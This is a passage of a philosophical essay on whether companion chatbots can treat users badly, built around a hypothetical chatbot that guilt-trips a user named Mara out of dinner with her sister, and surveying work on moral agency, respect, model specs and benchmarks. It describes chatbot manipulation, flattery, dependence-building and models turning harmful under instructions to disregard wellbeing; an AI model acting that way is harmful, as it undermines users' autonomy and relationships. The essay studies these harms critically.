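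Brey was responding to philosophers who count everyday objects as moral agents. Bruno Latour had pointed out that a police officer and a speed bump can enforce the same speed limit. Powers and Johnson had argued that a speed bump, unlike a pothole, is directed at something, because it is there to slow cars down. Brey replied that the intention to slow cars down belongs to the designers and traffic planners, not to the speed bump.

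Still, Brey doesn't think objects are morally neutral, and proposes to call them "moral factors". A moral factor is anything that helps shape a morally significant outcome or someone's moral behaviour. It can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. If the aim is safe driving, a speed bump is a positive, intentional factor. A pothole that happens to slow traffic is positive but accidental, and oil that someone pours on the road is negative and intentional. Brey assigns responsibility only to humans, but by studying how the factors interact, we can work out which people are responsible and redesign the whole arrangement.

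In Mara's case, the chatbot would be a negative factor in the loss of her evening. Whether it was an intentional factor would depend on what the company was trying to do. With these terms, Symons and Abumusab could get much of what they wanted from the Tesla example without having to call the car an agent.

But it also puts Mara's chatbot in the same category as a patch of oil. Brey stresses that we can reason with people but can deal with a speed bump only physically, by building, altering or removing it. We can do both with a chatbot, because Mara can argue with it and the company can alter it. Brey anticipated that future machines might deliberate about morality in ways similar to humans, but expected that they would still lack some of what full moral agency requires.

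### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a case specifically about language models. It goes as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
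4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet explains intrinsic intentionality by contrasting a thought with a thermometer reading. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty. When someone thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Commitment builds on intrinsic intentionality. A person who breaks a promise can later recognise that she broke it and own up to it. But someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure hasn't committed herself to anything, and we don't normally blame her.

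The title refers to how a model produces text. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the model calculates a score, z. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how much the probabilities favour the highest scores. The program then typically draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that at one point in the reply to Mara, only two tokens had a realistic chance of being drawn. At a temperature of 1, one had a 70% chance and would have led to "Have a lovely time", while the other had a 30% chance and led to the remark about loneliness. At a temperature of 0.5, the chances would have been about 84% and 16%. With a different draw, the same model would have answered the same message by wishing Mara a lovely time. It would be odd to say that the chatbot chose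 to be kind in one case and cruel in the other.

Keshet concludes that randomness makes the output less predictable without making the model its author. That seems right, but the more important question is whether the process that scores possible next tokens involves weighing reasons. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and Keshet would still deny that the model chose anything. Keshet thinks the scoring doesn't involve weighing reasons, because a model learns to predict the next token from statistical patterns in text and has little or no contact with the things the words are about.

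This describes only the first stage of a chatbot's training. Companies then usually train the model further on its own replies and reward the better ones, as DeepMind did with Sparrow. Chatbots have therefore learned more than which words tend to follow which, though this doesn't prove that they have commitments.

A more serious problem is that describing a system in terms of tokens may not rule out describing it in terms of reasons. A neuroscientist might describe Mara's decision to stay home entirely in terms of cells firing, and it would still have been her decision. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so we need to know why a brain could have it and a language model couldn't. Keshet replies to functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, that behaving like a thinker doesn't establish that anything means something *to* the system. That is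 true, but such behavior doesn't establish that nothing means anything to the system either.

Keshet's stronger point is that a model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but we can hold them to what they said. A chatbot's stated views can change so much with the wording of a request that it is hard to say what it is committed to.

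Keshet concedes, however, that we can evaluate a model's outputs, including by whether they conform to moral standards. This concession falls short of what Symons and Abumusab want, which is moral evaluation without praise or blame. Keshet distinguishes a thin kind of evaluation, which applies to anything whose output can be correct or incorrect, from a stronger kind that involves accountability. The judgment that the chatbot treated Mara badly falls between the two. It implies that she has a complaint, which a wrong thermometer reading wouldn't give her, but it doesn't hold the chatbot accountable.

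So the concession doesn't grant the judgment in dispute, but the argument doesn't rule it out either. To rule it out, Keshet would have to say that an output can violate our standards for treating people without anyone having treated anyone badly. That is conceivable, since Scrabble tiles that fall on the floor could happen to spell an insult. But the reply to Mara wasn't that kind of accident, because it responded to what she had said about her evening and her sister.

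### Acting without being social

Franda and Sansò, who hold that genuine social relations require emotions, can accept that chatbots act. One of their examples is software that trades on the stock market. Trading is a social activity when people do it, and a trading program could ruin someone, but nobody would say that the program had been greedy or had let the other party down. Franda and Sansò think that chatting with a program isn't social either.

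The appeal to emotions explains why a baby belongs in social life and a much more articulate chatbot may not, but it doesn't yet explain why treating someone badly should require emotions. One possible answer is that an insult matters because of what it expresses. If a stranger insults you, you learn that he looks down on you or doesn't care how you feel. A chatbot may have no contempt to express, and it may be indifferent to you only in the way the weather is. If so, Mara could be hurt by what her chatbot wrote, but she would be wrong to feel slighted. This answer works less well for guilt-tripping, since people often guilt-trip someone they love, and the pressure doesn't depend on thinking badly of that person.

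A quicker way to reach the same conclusion is to deny that Mara had a conversation. On this view, she typed and a program returned text. Symons and Abumusab object that this begs the question. Their objection is fair if the denial comes without an argument, but Franda and Sansò give an independent reason for theirs. Besides, someone who insists that it *was* a conversation, and infers that there must have been two social agents, also begs the question.

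Miyahara and Shimizu, in *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, also regard chatbots as simulations of social agents, and ask how a sensible person should respond to them. They discuss Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022, after more than six months of conversations with the company's LaMDA model, that it was sentient and that Google should respect its wishes. Miyahara and Shimizu draw on Aristotle, who thought a good quality becomes a fault when taken too far. Listening with compassion to a plea for better treatment is usually good, but someone who does so whenever a machine produces the right words lacks practical wisdom. She should step back from the impression that someone is speaking to her and take in the wider situation.

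Mara would have done well to follow this advice, since the plea came from an app. But the advice is hardest for lonely people to follow, and they may be the most likely to hear such pleas from a chatbot. It is also about how people should treat chatbots, so it can't settle whether a chatbot can treat people badly.

### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think it is a mistake to ask whether a chatbot has agency. In their view, agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property that an individual person or machine has in any amount, and it is inseparable from accountability. They borrow Enfield and Kockelman's division of agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise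 and blame, and having rights and duties to act in certain ways and to give reasons for those actions. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an artificial agent from the mid-1990s. All six included control and design, but only one included any form of accountability.

They make the same criticism of Symons and Abumusab, who let agency vary with the context but still treat it as something an individual system has. The criticism applies to the comparison of the bird with the cloud, where the difference depends only on the bird and the cloud. It has less force against the idea that a chatbot is a social agent only where people accept it as one.

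Timaite and Castelle suggest that users ask whether they would blame the system for a failure, whether it is answerable for what it did, and whether they would give it a present and expect one back. They expect at least some of these questions to sound absurd, and they cite research by Stuart and Kneer suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. They also think it would be pointless to blame a model that can't learn from the experience. This objection only partly applies to companion chatbots, because one with a stored memory can record a complaint and behave differently the next day.

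If agency is something people grant, though, they could grant it to chatbots, as Timaite and Castelle accept. They write that language models already are agents, but only for the researchers who treat them as capable of deceiving and scheming, and they think custom or law might one day make machines accountable. So their argument supports judging only people under present practices, but not under all future ones. Their warning about "agency washing" is more immediately useful, because a company has an obvious interest in persuading the public that its product acted on its own. Behdadi and Munthe think the debate over artificial moral agents is stuck between rival definitions, and that philosophers should instead ask how far to include such systems in practices that normally assume responsible participants.

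### A character who answers back

Voinea, Register and colleagues, in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), ask why anyone would do what a chatbot urges when they know it isn't a person. Their cases include a Belgian man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. They look for an answer in Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, which compares reading a novel to a children's game of make-believe. In such a game, a cup can be a prop that stands for a stethoscope, and the players accept rules about what to imagine. A novel is a prop too. In Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, Myshkin has epilepsy, and a reader who denies it isn't playing the game. Readers and filmgoers can be strongly moved without believing the story is real.

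Mallory has applied this theory to chatbots. The text on the screen is the prop, and users imagine that somebody meant it, although it is strictly meaningless according to most theories of meaning. On this account, people can become attached to a chatbot without being deluded. Some users describe their experience this way. One user of a chatbot that imitated a dead man said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him." Another compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels.

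If Mara was doing this, the loneliness belonged to a character, and characters don't do anything to real people. That also gives us a reason to deny that she really conversed with anyone, without simply assuming that conversation requires agents.

Someone must still answer for harm that a fiction causes. To work out who, Voinea and colleagues compare three kinds of fiction:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
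| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creator's control | Complete until publication, then almost none | Sets the rules and can update them after release | Less control over content than a game developer has, but can restrict and update it after release |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with each exchange |
| User's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within set limits | Helps to create the story |
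| Experience | Has natural stopping points | Sometimes continuous, but usually has clear breaks | Available at any time, in the middle of daily life |

Voinea and colleagues argue that a chatbot company is more responsible than a novelist for the harm its product does, even though users create so much of the story. They hold that people are responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, but Goethe couldn't control how readers took the book or change the copies they already had. The developer of the online game *League of Legends* can detect abusive behaviour among players and intervene. A chatbot company can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change the product quickly. Replika, for example, reduced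 its chatbots' capacity for erotic role play after they had sexually harassed users. A company can be responsible without being able to predict the exact sentence that will do harm, as long as it can foresee that kind of harm.

Voinea and colleagues add that companies deliberately make the fiction "leaky" by putting the character in an interface that looks like any other messaging app and giving it a memory and a habit of flattering the user. In one of their examples, a chatbot tells a user it missed her when she didn't write the day before, which is very close to what Mara's chatbot did. They recommend reminding users during the conversation that the character is fictional, and limiting features that encourage attachment. If grave harms recur despite such measures, they think the company may have to withdraw the product.

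This is a persuasive argument for holding companies responsible, although closer monitoring also means more surveillance of very private conversations. But it doesn't depend on the theory of fiction. A company that could foresee the harm and had the means to prevent it is responsible whether the chatbot is a character, a tool or a limited agent. Similarly, a man who knows that his dog bites and walks it without a lead is responsible when it bites someone, even though the dog did the biting.

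The theory of fiction also has trouble with users who aren't pretending. Walton holds that to take part in make-believe, you must at least regard yourself as subject to the rules of the game, and Lemoine evidently didn't think he was playing one. Voinea and colleagues accept that some users, including children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments, may confuse the fiction with reality, and they hold companies responsible for encouraging this. But the theory then describes how these users should engage with chatbots rather than how they do, so it fits worst the people who are probably most at risk of mistreatment. Surveys are little help in estimating how many such users there are, because someone who tells a pollster that a chatbot is her friend may not mean it literally.

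Someone who willingly takes part in a fiction can still have a complaint about how she is treated. Suppose an actor in an interactive play knows that a woman in the front row is not getting on with her sister. In character, he tells her that her sister never understood her. She knows it is a play, but she could still reasonably feel that he had treated her badly. Her complaint would be against the actor, not the character. With Mara's chatbot, the nearest thing to an actor is the language model that produces the character's lines. Whether the model could be at fault in the way the actor is depends on whether it has the right kind of mind, and we can't learn that from the theory of fiction.

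### Who wronged Mara?

Those who judge only people would say that the chatbot didn't treat Mara badly, but that someone at the company may have. Nobody there knew about that particular reply, but they may have known, or could easily have found out, that the persona tended to make people feel guilty for leaving. They may also have rewarded the model for long conversations without checking how it prolonged them. In either case they wronged her, even though none of them wrote the reply. If they took reasonable care and the reply was a fluke, then nobody wronged her, and she was unlucky, like someone hit by a slate from a well-kept roof.

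The man under the slate can't tell whether the landlord wronged him until he knows how well the landlord looked after the roof, so it shouldn't seem strange that Mara would need to see the company's records to find out whether anyone had treated her badly. The position is also right that, as far as anyone can tell, the chatbot isn't a fit target for blame. It is least convincing about the freak reply. Calling both the reply and the falling slate bad luck leaves out what would be Mara's main complaint, that the chatbot, unlike a slate, used what she had told it about her family to make her stay at home.

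Her sister, who spent the evening waiting in a restaurant, also has a complaint. It is against Mara, who decided to stay at home and can apologise for it.

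## The case for judging how the interaction treats the user

Mara can see what is wrong with the message without the company's records, though she might need them to find out whether anyone there had wronged her. Suppose a council refuses a man's housing application in a letter that makes fun of his spelling. He can tell the letter is insulting without knowing whether a clerk or a computer program produced it. Some researchers think we can judge chatbots the same way, by looking at how the exchange treats the user, without first settling what the chatbot is.

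Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, call this an interactional approach. Developers commonly want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alberts and colleagues think these aims draw attention away from the situation in which someone reads a reply and towards its content, such as whether it is accurate or contains a slur. "Well done!" is harmless by itself, but it sounds sarcastic if a fitness app adds it to the news that you took no steps today.

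They also claim that how a user feels treated "carries its own moral weight", whether or not the system can intend offence. This claim needs defending, because if a chatbot can't mean anything by its words, a user who feels insulted may be mistaken.

### Being polite to a computer

Part of the defence comes from a line of research known as "computers are social actors", after a 1994 paper by Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber. Its main finding is that people apply ordinary social norms to computers, even ones with almost no humanlike features. In one early experiment, people used a computer and then rated its performance, some in front of that computer and others away from it. The ratings tended to be higher in front of the computer, much as people are kinder about a colleague's presentation when the colleague is in the room.

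Alberts had also collected complaints about simple machines in earlier work with two other researchers. People described self-checkout machines that embarrassed them in public for failing to scan an item, and a notification that congratulated them on something trivial. They knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant to offend, but they still tended to say the machine had been rude or patronising to them.

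These findings show how people react, but not whether the reaction is right. Someone who is polite to a computer may be following a habit that makes no sense there. But the findings do undermine the reply that a hurt user has misunderstood the technology, because the people at the self-checkout understood it well enough and felt humiliated anyway. A company that gives its product a friendly voice can therefore expect people to take the product's remarks personally, including people who know exactly what they are talking to.

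### Three ways of looking at the same app

Alberts and colleagues describe three nested levels for analysing a system. The widest covers every technology, because designers' assumptions affect its users. The next covers interactive systems, which people tend to treat as if they acted with intentions. The innermost covers systems that imitate human qualities. A system moves inwards as it gives more social cues, such as calling itself "I" or taking on the role of a friend, and as it appears to act more independently, for example by starting conversations.

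Mara's app can be judged at all three levels. We can ask whether its default settings expose her private conversations, or whether a colour-blind person could use it. We can ask whether it interrupts her with notifications at work. And we can ask how it speaks to her when she says she is going out. Because the levels are nested, we can criticise the chatbot's reply and still criticise the designers' choices. This should reassure those who worry that talking about a chatbot's conduct excuses companies.

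At the innermost level, Alberts and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an interaction can do harm:

| Kind of harm | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Direct and overt | Calling the user names, or pointing out a weakness tactlessly |
| Direct but covert | Giving unnecessary help in a condescending way |
| Misleading the user into harmful behaviour | Saying that a poisonous plant is edible |
| Manipulating the user | Using guilt or pressure, as in "Why are you ignoring me?" |
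| Building up over time | Making the same mistake again after the user has corrected it |

A filter for offensive words would catch some of the overt cases but few others. The covert ones depend on context, because a grandmother may find a sentence condescending that her grandson finds helpful. Harm that builds up over time may not be visible in any single reply. Using a wrong name once is a mistake, but a companion chatbot that keeps using the name of a user's dead husband after she has asked it to stop is treating her badly by any ordinary standard.

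### What respect would require

The table needs a principle behind it to be more than a list of things people dislike. Alberts and colleagues choose respect, in a sense taken from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Respect in this sense means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, and we owe it to everybody. It differs from the respect we show by admiring someone, which she may or may not deserve.

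They find that such respect has to recognise several things. Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy stresses people's ability to make their own choices, but someone can leave your choices alone and still treat you with disrespect. The philosopher Adam Cureton describes people who talk to a disabled woman's carer instead of to her, or who finish her sentences and use a baby voice. They may not stop her from doing anything, but they treat her as less capable than she is and her thoughts as less worth hearing.

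Alberts and colleagues turn this into practical guidance using a theory from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. The theory holds that people everywhere need to feel that they act by their own choice (autonomy), that they are capable (competence), and that others recognise and understand them (relatedness). People's motivation and wellbeing suffer when those around them don't support these needs. Alberts and colleagues derive three classes of duty from the theory and the philosophy.

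First, a chatbot should affirm the user's autonomy. It shouldn't manipulate her or act on her behalf without permission, and it should let her ask questions and negotiate how it speaks to her. Second, it should affirm her competence by explaining its own abilities clearly, waiting for her to ask before giving extra help, and avoiding baby talk unless she wants it. Third, it should affirm her self-worth, which includes remembering which subjects are painful for her and not dismissing what she says.

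One of the duties in this last group is to express regret only if the regret can show in later behaviour. A chatbot that says sorry and then forgets the conversation breaks this duty. An apology from Mara's companion that kept this duty might settle that the companion won't do the same thing again, which is part of what people want from an apology.

The duty to remember is more awkward, because a companion can avoid a painful subject only if it has a record of it, and the same record reveals where the user is vulnerable. Mara's chatbot could mention her sister in the reply because Mara had talked about her. Alberts and colleagues suggest storing only what a user would expect the system to remember or what would hurt most if it forgot, but a family quarrel probably meets both criteria.

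Dina Babushkina argued in 2022 that a robot can be disrespectful only as a go-between that reveals the attitudes of the people behind it. Alberts and colleagues answer that this may be true of a machine with fixed behaviour, but designers can't fully control what a language model writes. They are right that we can't infer the designers' attitudes from each reply, but that doesn't mean the chatbot has an attitude of its own. Alberts and colleagues avoid that conclusion by defining respect in terms of behaviour, so that a system treats someone respectfully if it behaves in a way that *suggests* proper regard for her.

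### The same words from a friend and from a tutor

Respect in this sense is the same for everyone, but much of what we expect from people depends on who they are to us. A bank doesn't wrong you by forgetting your birthday, for example. An article on the technology site Stuff gives the example of a chatbot that insists on changing the subject when a user tells it she feels depressed.

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she feels depressed, and it replies, "Let's get back to your essay." If the company offers the chatbot as a friend, the reply is cold, because friends are supposed to care more about how you are than about your essay. If the chatbot is a writing tutor, the same reply may be reasonable, because a tutor isn't there to treat depression and could do harm by trying. A better reply would acknowledge what she said and suggest someone she could talk to before returning to the essay,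 but she couldn't fairly complain that the tutor had failed to console her.

A tutor's role doesn't excuse everything. If the student had written that she was planning to kill herself, no decent tutor would go back to discussing her essay, and Alberts and colleagues count abruptly changing the subject as dismissive. The general duties seem to set a minimum, and the role adds to it. A therapist has still more obligations. A friend can reasonably say "I missed you last week", but a therapist who said it to a patient after a missed session would be making his own feelings her concern.

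It is less clear that the norms for human friends should apply to artificial ones. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults about seven relationships, including close friends, romantic partners, teacher and student, and mental health provider and patient. Some participants read about two humans, and others about a human and a superintelligent AI ten years from now. They rated how closely each party should follow four kinds of norm: care (helping without keeping count), hierarchy, transaction (fair exchange) and mating (romance and sex).

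To compare the answers, the researchers used a statistic that measures the largest gap between two distributions:

D = max |F_human(x) − F_AI(x)|

F(x) is the share of participants whose rating was x or lower. D is 0 if the two groups answered identically and 1 if their answers didn't overlap at all. D was only 0.08 for romantic behaviour between teacher and student, because both groups thought it was inappropriate. For romantic partners, the answers about transaction were also similar (D = 0.15), but those about romantic behaviour differed widely.

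People tended to resist applying norms of care and mating to relationships with an AI. They also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every role, even when the AI was the human's teacher.

This makes it harder to judge Mara's companion as a friend. If people don't think the norms of friendship apply to artificial friends, perhaps the companion broke none. But the participants were imagining a superintelligent AI, not a phone app, and what most people expect doesn't settle what is right, since patients once expected doctors to make decisions for them. The company also invited people to rely on the product as a friend, so it can hardly object when they judge it as one. And if Mara owes an artificial friend no care, the message about its loneliness was worse, because it pressed her to honour an obligation she didn't have.

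Roles can also change during a conversation, particularly with general-purpose chatbots. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet may be talking about her divorce an hour later. Nobody has announced a new role, but a brisk reply that would have suited the spreadsheet question now seems unkind.

### Feeling well treated

People can feel well treated because they don't know what is going on, so their feelings are an unreliable guide to how a chatbot treats them. A chatbot that calls every poem brilliant will leave many poets feeling respected, while one that politely points out a weak second verse may hurt them. Sycophancy also harms people's judgment and relationships, but users' feelings would be an unreliable guide even if it didn't.

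*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* describes a month-long experiment with the companion chatbot Day. In interviews after the conversations had ended, researchers showed participants the chatbot's strategies and the profiles it had built of them. Some felt empowered, while others were disenchanted and felt that someone had been secretly steering them. Day's past behavior could not have changed. If users' feelings were the only standard, the disenchanted participants would have been well treated until the interview and badly treated afterwards, even though the messages were the same.

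This objection only partly applies to Alberts and colleagues, because the duties they propose rule out manipulation whether or not the user notices it. But they often write about affirming a person's *sense* of autonomy, and the psychological theory they rely on is about felt needs. A skilled manipulator leaves his victim's sense of autonomy intact, so she thinks, for example, that staying home was her own idea. To explain why this is wrong, we need to say that autonomy itself matters, not only the feeling of it.

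One possible test is whether the user would still accept the treatment if she knew how and why the system produces it. The poet who learned that the chatbot praised everything would probably feel cheated. The test is imperfect because Day's participants reacted differently to similar disclosures, and a very lonely person might accept almost anything. But it explains why hidden flattery is bad treatment and why a coach whose client has asked for constant encouragement may be doing nothing wrong.

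Users' feelings still count as evidence of whether an interaction is respectful. If hundreds of users tell a designer that the product is condescending, the designer shouldn't reply that they misunderstand respect.

### Can a chatbot show respect at all?

In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) raise a deeper objection, arguing that genuine respect between persons must be mutual and that a chatbot can't return it.

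Van der Rijt and colleagues also start from Darwall, but from his later account of what happens when one person makes a demand of another. If a man is standing on your foot, you can tell him to move without first persuading him that less pain would make the world better. Your demand asserts your own standing and treats him as someone who can recognise it and respond. If he thinks your demand is unfair, he can show respect by giving you his honest reasons for refusing. Chatbots can produce the words for all this, but van der Rijt and colleagues hold that they can't respond to moral reasons or have the attitudes that would make the words sincere.

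They conclude that a user who treats a chatbot as an equal is failing to respect *herself*. She submits to it by accepting that it has a kind of authority over her when it recognises no such authority in her. They compare her to the Roman senators in the legend of Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula wanted to make consul. It would be degrading for the senators to have to ask the horse for its opinion and take its views seriously, although the horse, unlike a chatbot, couldn't fool anybody.

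Van der Rijt and colleagues think that only some uses of chatbots are degrading. Asking for a weather forecast is fine, because it is like using a cash machine. Asking which sources on the Middle East are reliable is riskier, since reliability calls for judgment. Taking a complaint to a helpdesk chatbot is worse, because someone who complains usually wants an acknowledgement as well as a refund. Companion chatbots are the worst case, since their purpose is to be treated as something that cares. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that companions may relieve loneliness but think that this doesn't remove the offence, because putting your interests ahead of your dignity is a way of failing to respect yourself.

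Some of this seems too severe. Asking for advice doesn't obviously give the adviser authority over you. People consult horoscopes and self-help books without submitting to them, and Mara could ask her chatbot about a family argument and then ignore the answer. A user who knows she is pretending isn't clearly accepting anyone's authority either. Van der Rijt and colleagues reply that companies don't always present companions as make-believe and that even experienced users may slip into believing in them. That is a good reason to criticise the companies, but a weaker reason to say that the users have debased themselves.

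The objection does show that Alberts and colleagues are using "respect" in a reduced sense. A chatbot can avoid talking down to someone, but if van der Rijt and colleagues are right about what chatbots lack, it can't give her the recognition that she would get from a person. The two papers also recommend different things. Alberts and colleagues want chatbots to remember what matters to people and respond to them as individuals. Van der Rijt and colleagues want designers to stop imitating human features, so for them a chatbot that performed respect more convincingly would be a greater temptation. (Alberts and colleagues do allow that for some tasks an ordinary menu would be better, partly because no one feels guilty about closing a menu.)

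The disagreement is about what kind of product to build, and it doesn't rule out judging the ones that exist. The dignity objection even supplies a useful standard, which is that a chatbot shouldn't press claims on its own behalf that it has no standing to make. The remark to Mara about being lonely made such a claim. If she stayed home because she thought she owed the chatbot her company, she was in something like the senators' position.

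### Writing the standards down

Companies already set standards for how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI publishes its standards in a Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

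Two of the values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec, supporting human agency and care, come close to what Alberts and colleagues ask for. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following the relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also added guidance on using context, including memories of earlier conversations, and dropped much of its detailed advice on style.

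None of this requires OpenAI to decide whether its models are agents. But general values can conflict. Suppose Mara had told her companion to beg her to stay whenever she went out, because she liked to feel wanted. Begging would be faithful to her intent, but concern for her agency might count against it on the night of the dinner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases, and considers the document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The flexibility also makes compliance harder to check, since it is easy to tell whether a model obeyed a rule against pet names but much harder to tell whether it followed "relevant social norms".

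A written standard also tells us only what a company wants. To find out what chatbots do, researchers have to test them.

### Testing how chatbots treat people

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, identified 31 themes in 53 Reddit posts about companionship with a chatbot. The themes included grief, love and preferring the chatbot to people. Three language models each wrote four messages on every theme, and the researchers removed four weak ones, which left 368. They sent the messages to four models and used a fifth to score the replies for traits that reinforce companionship or maintain boundaries. Traits that reinforce companionship include flattery, claims to humanlike feelings, attempts to keep the user talking and suggestions that AI is better than human company. Traits that maintain boundaries include pointing the user towards other people and refusing a human role.

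All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. When a user said that only the chatbot truly understood her, OpenAI's o3-mini offered to be there "anytime", while Anthropic's Claude gently encouraged her to look after her human relationships too. Of the behaviors that reinforce companionship, the models least often suggested that AI is better than human company. More worryingly, Kaffee and colleagues found that the models maintained boundaries less as users became more vulnerable. The models readily explained their limits when a user said that the chatbot was "growing", but did so less reliably when users were in distress.

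Companies have since replaced these models. A more basic limitation is that the test treats a follow-up question as a way of keeping the user talking. It therefore counts "Is there anything on your mind?" against a chatbot in the same category as a plea not to leave, although the question is ordinary good manners. The scores measure how much a chatbot behaves like a companion, and whether that is bad depends on the chatbot's role and on the user.

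Building Humane Technology's HumaneBench comes closer to measuring whether a chatbot acts in the user's interest. It covers 800 situations, from a teenager's worries about her body to pressure in an unhealthy relationship, and tests for qualities such as honesty and respect for the user's attention. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that most chatbots behaved safely by default. But about two-thirds of the fifteen models turned harmful when the testers told them to disregard people's wellbeing, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. A company that sells a companion chatbot therefore can't show that its product treats people well by citing good scores for the underlying model, because its own instructions may change how the model behaves.

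Testing for slow harms and the role of context calls for longer conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a 2026 test that uses them. The researchers defined 809 behaviours, some good and some bad, and wrote six scenarios for each, half with a teenage user and half with an adult. They ran every scenario with ten models, for a total of 48,540 conversations. One language model played the user and another judged the results.

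The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they often encouraged healthy coping, but they avoided soliciting further engagement just 1.7% of the time and avoided pet names and endearments 13.3% of the time. Some failures appeared only as the conversation went on. One model gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, but told them to turn it down when they pressed for a definite answer.

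These were stress tests, in which the simulated user had a hidden aim that put pressure on the model, so the 1.7% doesn't measure how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use. The researchers also had outside experts check a sample, and the experts' majority view matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases. But the experts often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, depending on the behaviour. That is low, and better software won't necessarily raise it, because people disagree about how others should treat them.

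### Was it a bad way to treat Mara?

Mara's case is easier than many of those. The reply disparaged her sister and used guilt to influence what Mara did with her evening, and Alberts and colleagues list that use of guilt as manipulation. A friend could have said "I'll miss you, have a good time", but a good friend wouldn't have made her choose. The same reply would have been worse from a therapist and bizarre from a tutor. Even if Mara had enjoyed feeling needed, she would still have had less chance to decide for herself whether she wanted to go.

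On this approach, it would also have been bad to send her the scripted "I'll be so lonely without you", though perhaps less harmful, since that line doesn't mention her sister.

However, saying that someone was treated badly normally implies that somebody or something treated them that way. Supporters of this approach can at least say that a companion shouldn't send people such messages and that Mara has good reason to complain about this one. That is enough for a designer to decide what to change and for Mara to decide whether to keep the app, but not for her to know whom to resent.

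The verdict also depends on what Mara had asked for. If she had been writing a story with the chatbot and wanted a jealous character, the same two sentences could have been right. They would have stopped being right when she said she really was leaving for dinner.

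## How chatbots compare with adult humans as moral agents

None of the views so far implies that Mara should resent the chatbot itself. Her resentment would make sense only if the chatbot could act for moral reasons and answer for what it did, as a typical adult can. Many philosophers think this requires phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that they haven't shown that it does.

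In Semler's thought experiment, philosophers help engineers build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. The robot would still have access consciousness, which means it could use the information it takes in for purposes such as memory and reasoning. If it touched a hot stove, it could pull its hand away and avoid the stove next time, but it would feel no pain.

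Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave an easier argument in 2004 that machines can be moral agents. They held, roughly, that anything that meets their three conditions for agency is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. They called this a "mind-less morality". On their view, a program could be the source of an evil, and people could correct or delete it, even though it isn't responsible in the way a person is. Mara's chatbot would very probably qualify, but so might a spam filter that learned to delete emails about hospital appointments. Semler calls such accounts highly revisionary and tries to show that machines can meet the stricter standards philosophers usually apply to people, which is harder but more relevant to blame.

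### Acting and understanding without feeling

Semler takes four capacities that moral agency seems to require and argues that a being could have each of them without consciousness.

To be a moral agent, a robot must be able to act, which on the standard view requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Most beliefs don't feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich acts on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but she may never think about it. The leading theories define beliefs as internal representations, as patterns in behaviour, or by their causes and effects, and none of these definitions includes feelings. Desires are a harder case, because wanting something often feels like something. But a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing, and she can want to share her knowledge in the same way. Intentions seem more like plans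 than feelings.

A critic might reply that the teacher's desires eventually lead to something she would feel, such as satisfaction when the class understands. Semler answers that the teacher doesn't feel this satisfaction while she is looking for the marker, so it is unclear why it should be part of wanting one. That seems right about the marker, but it is less clear whether a being that never felt anything could want something for its own sake. The teacher example can't settle that, because she has feelings about plenty of other things.

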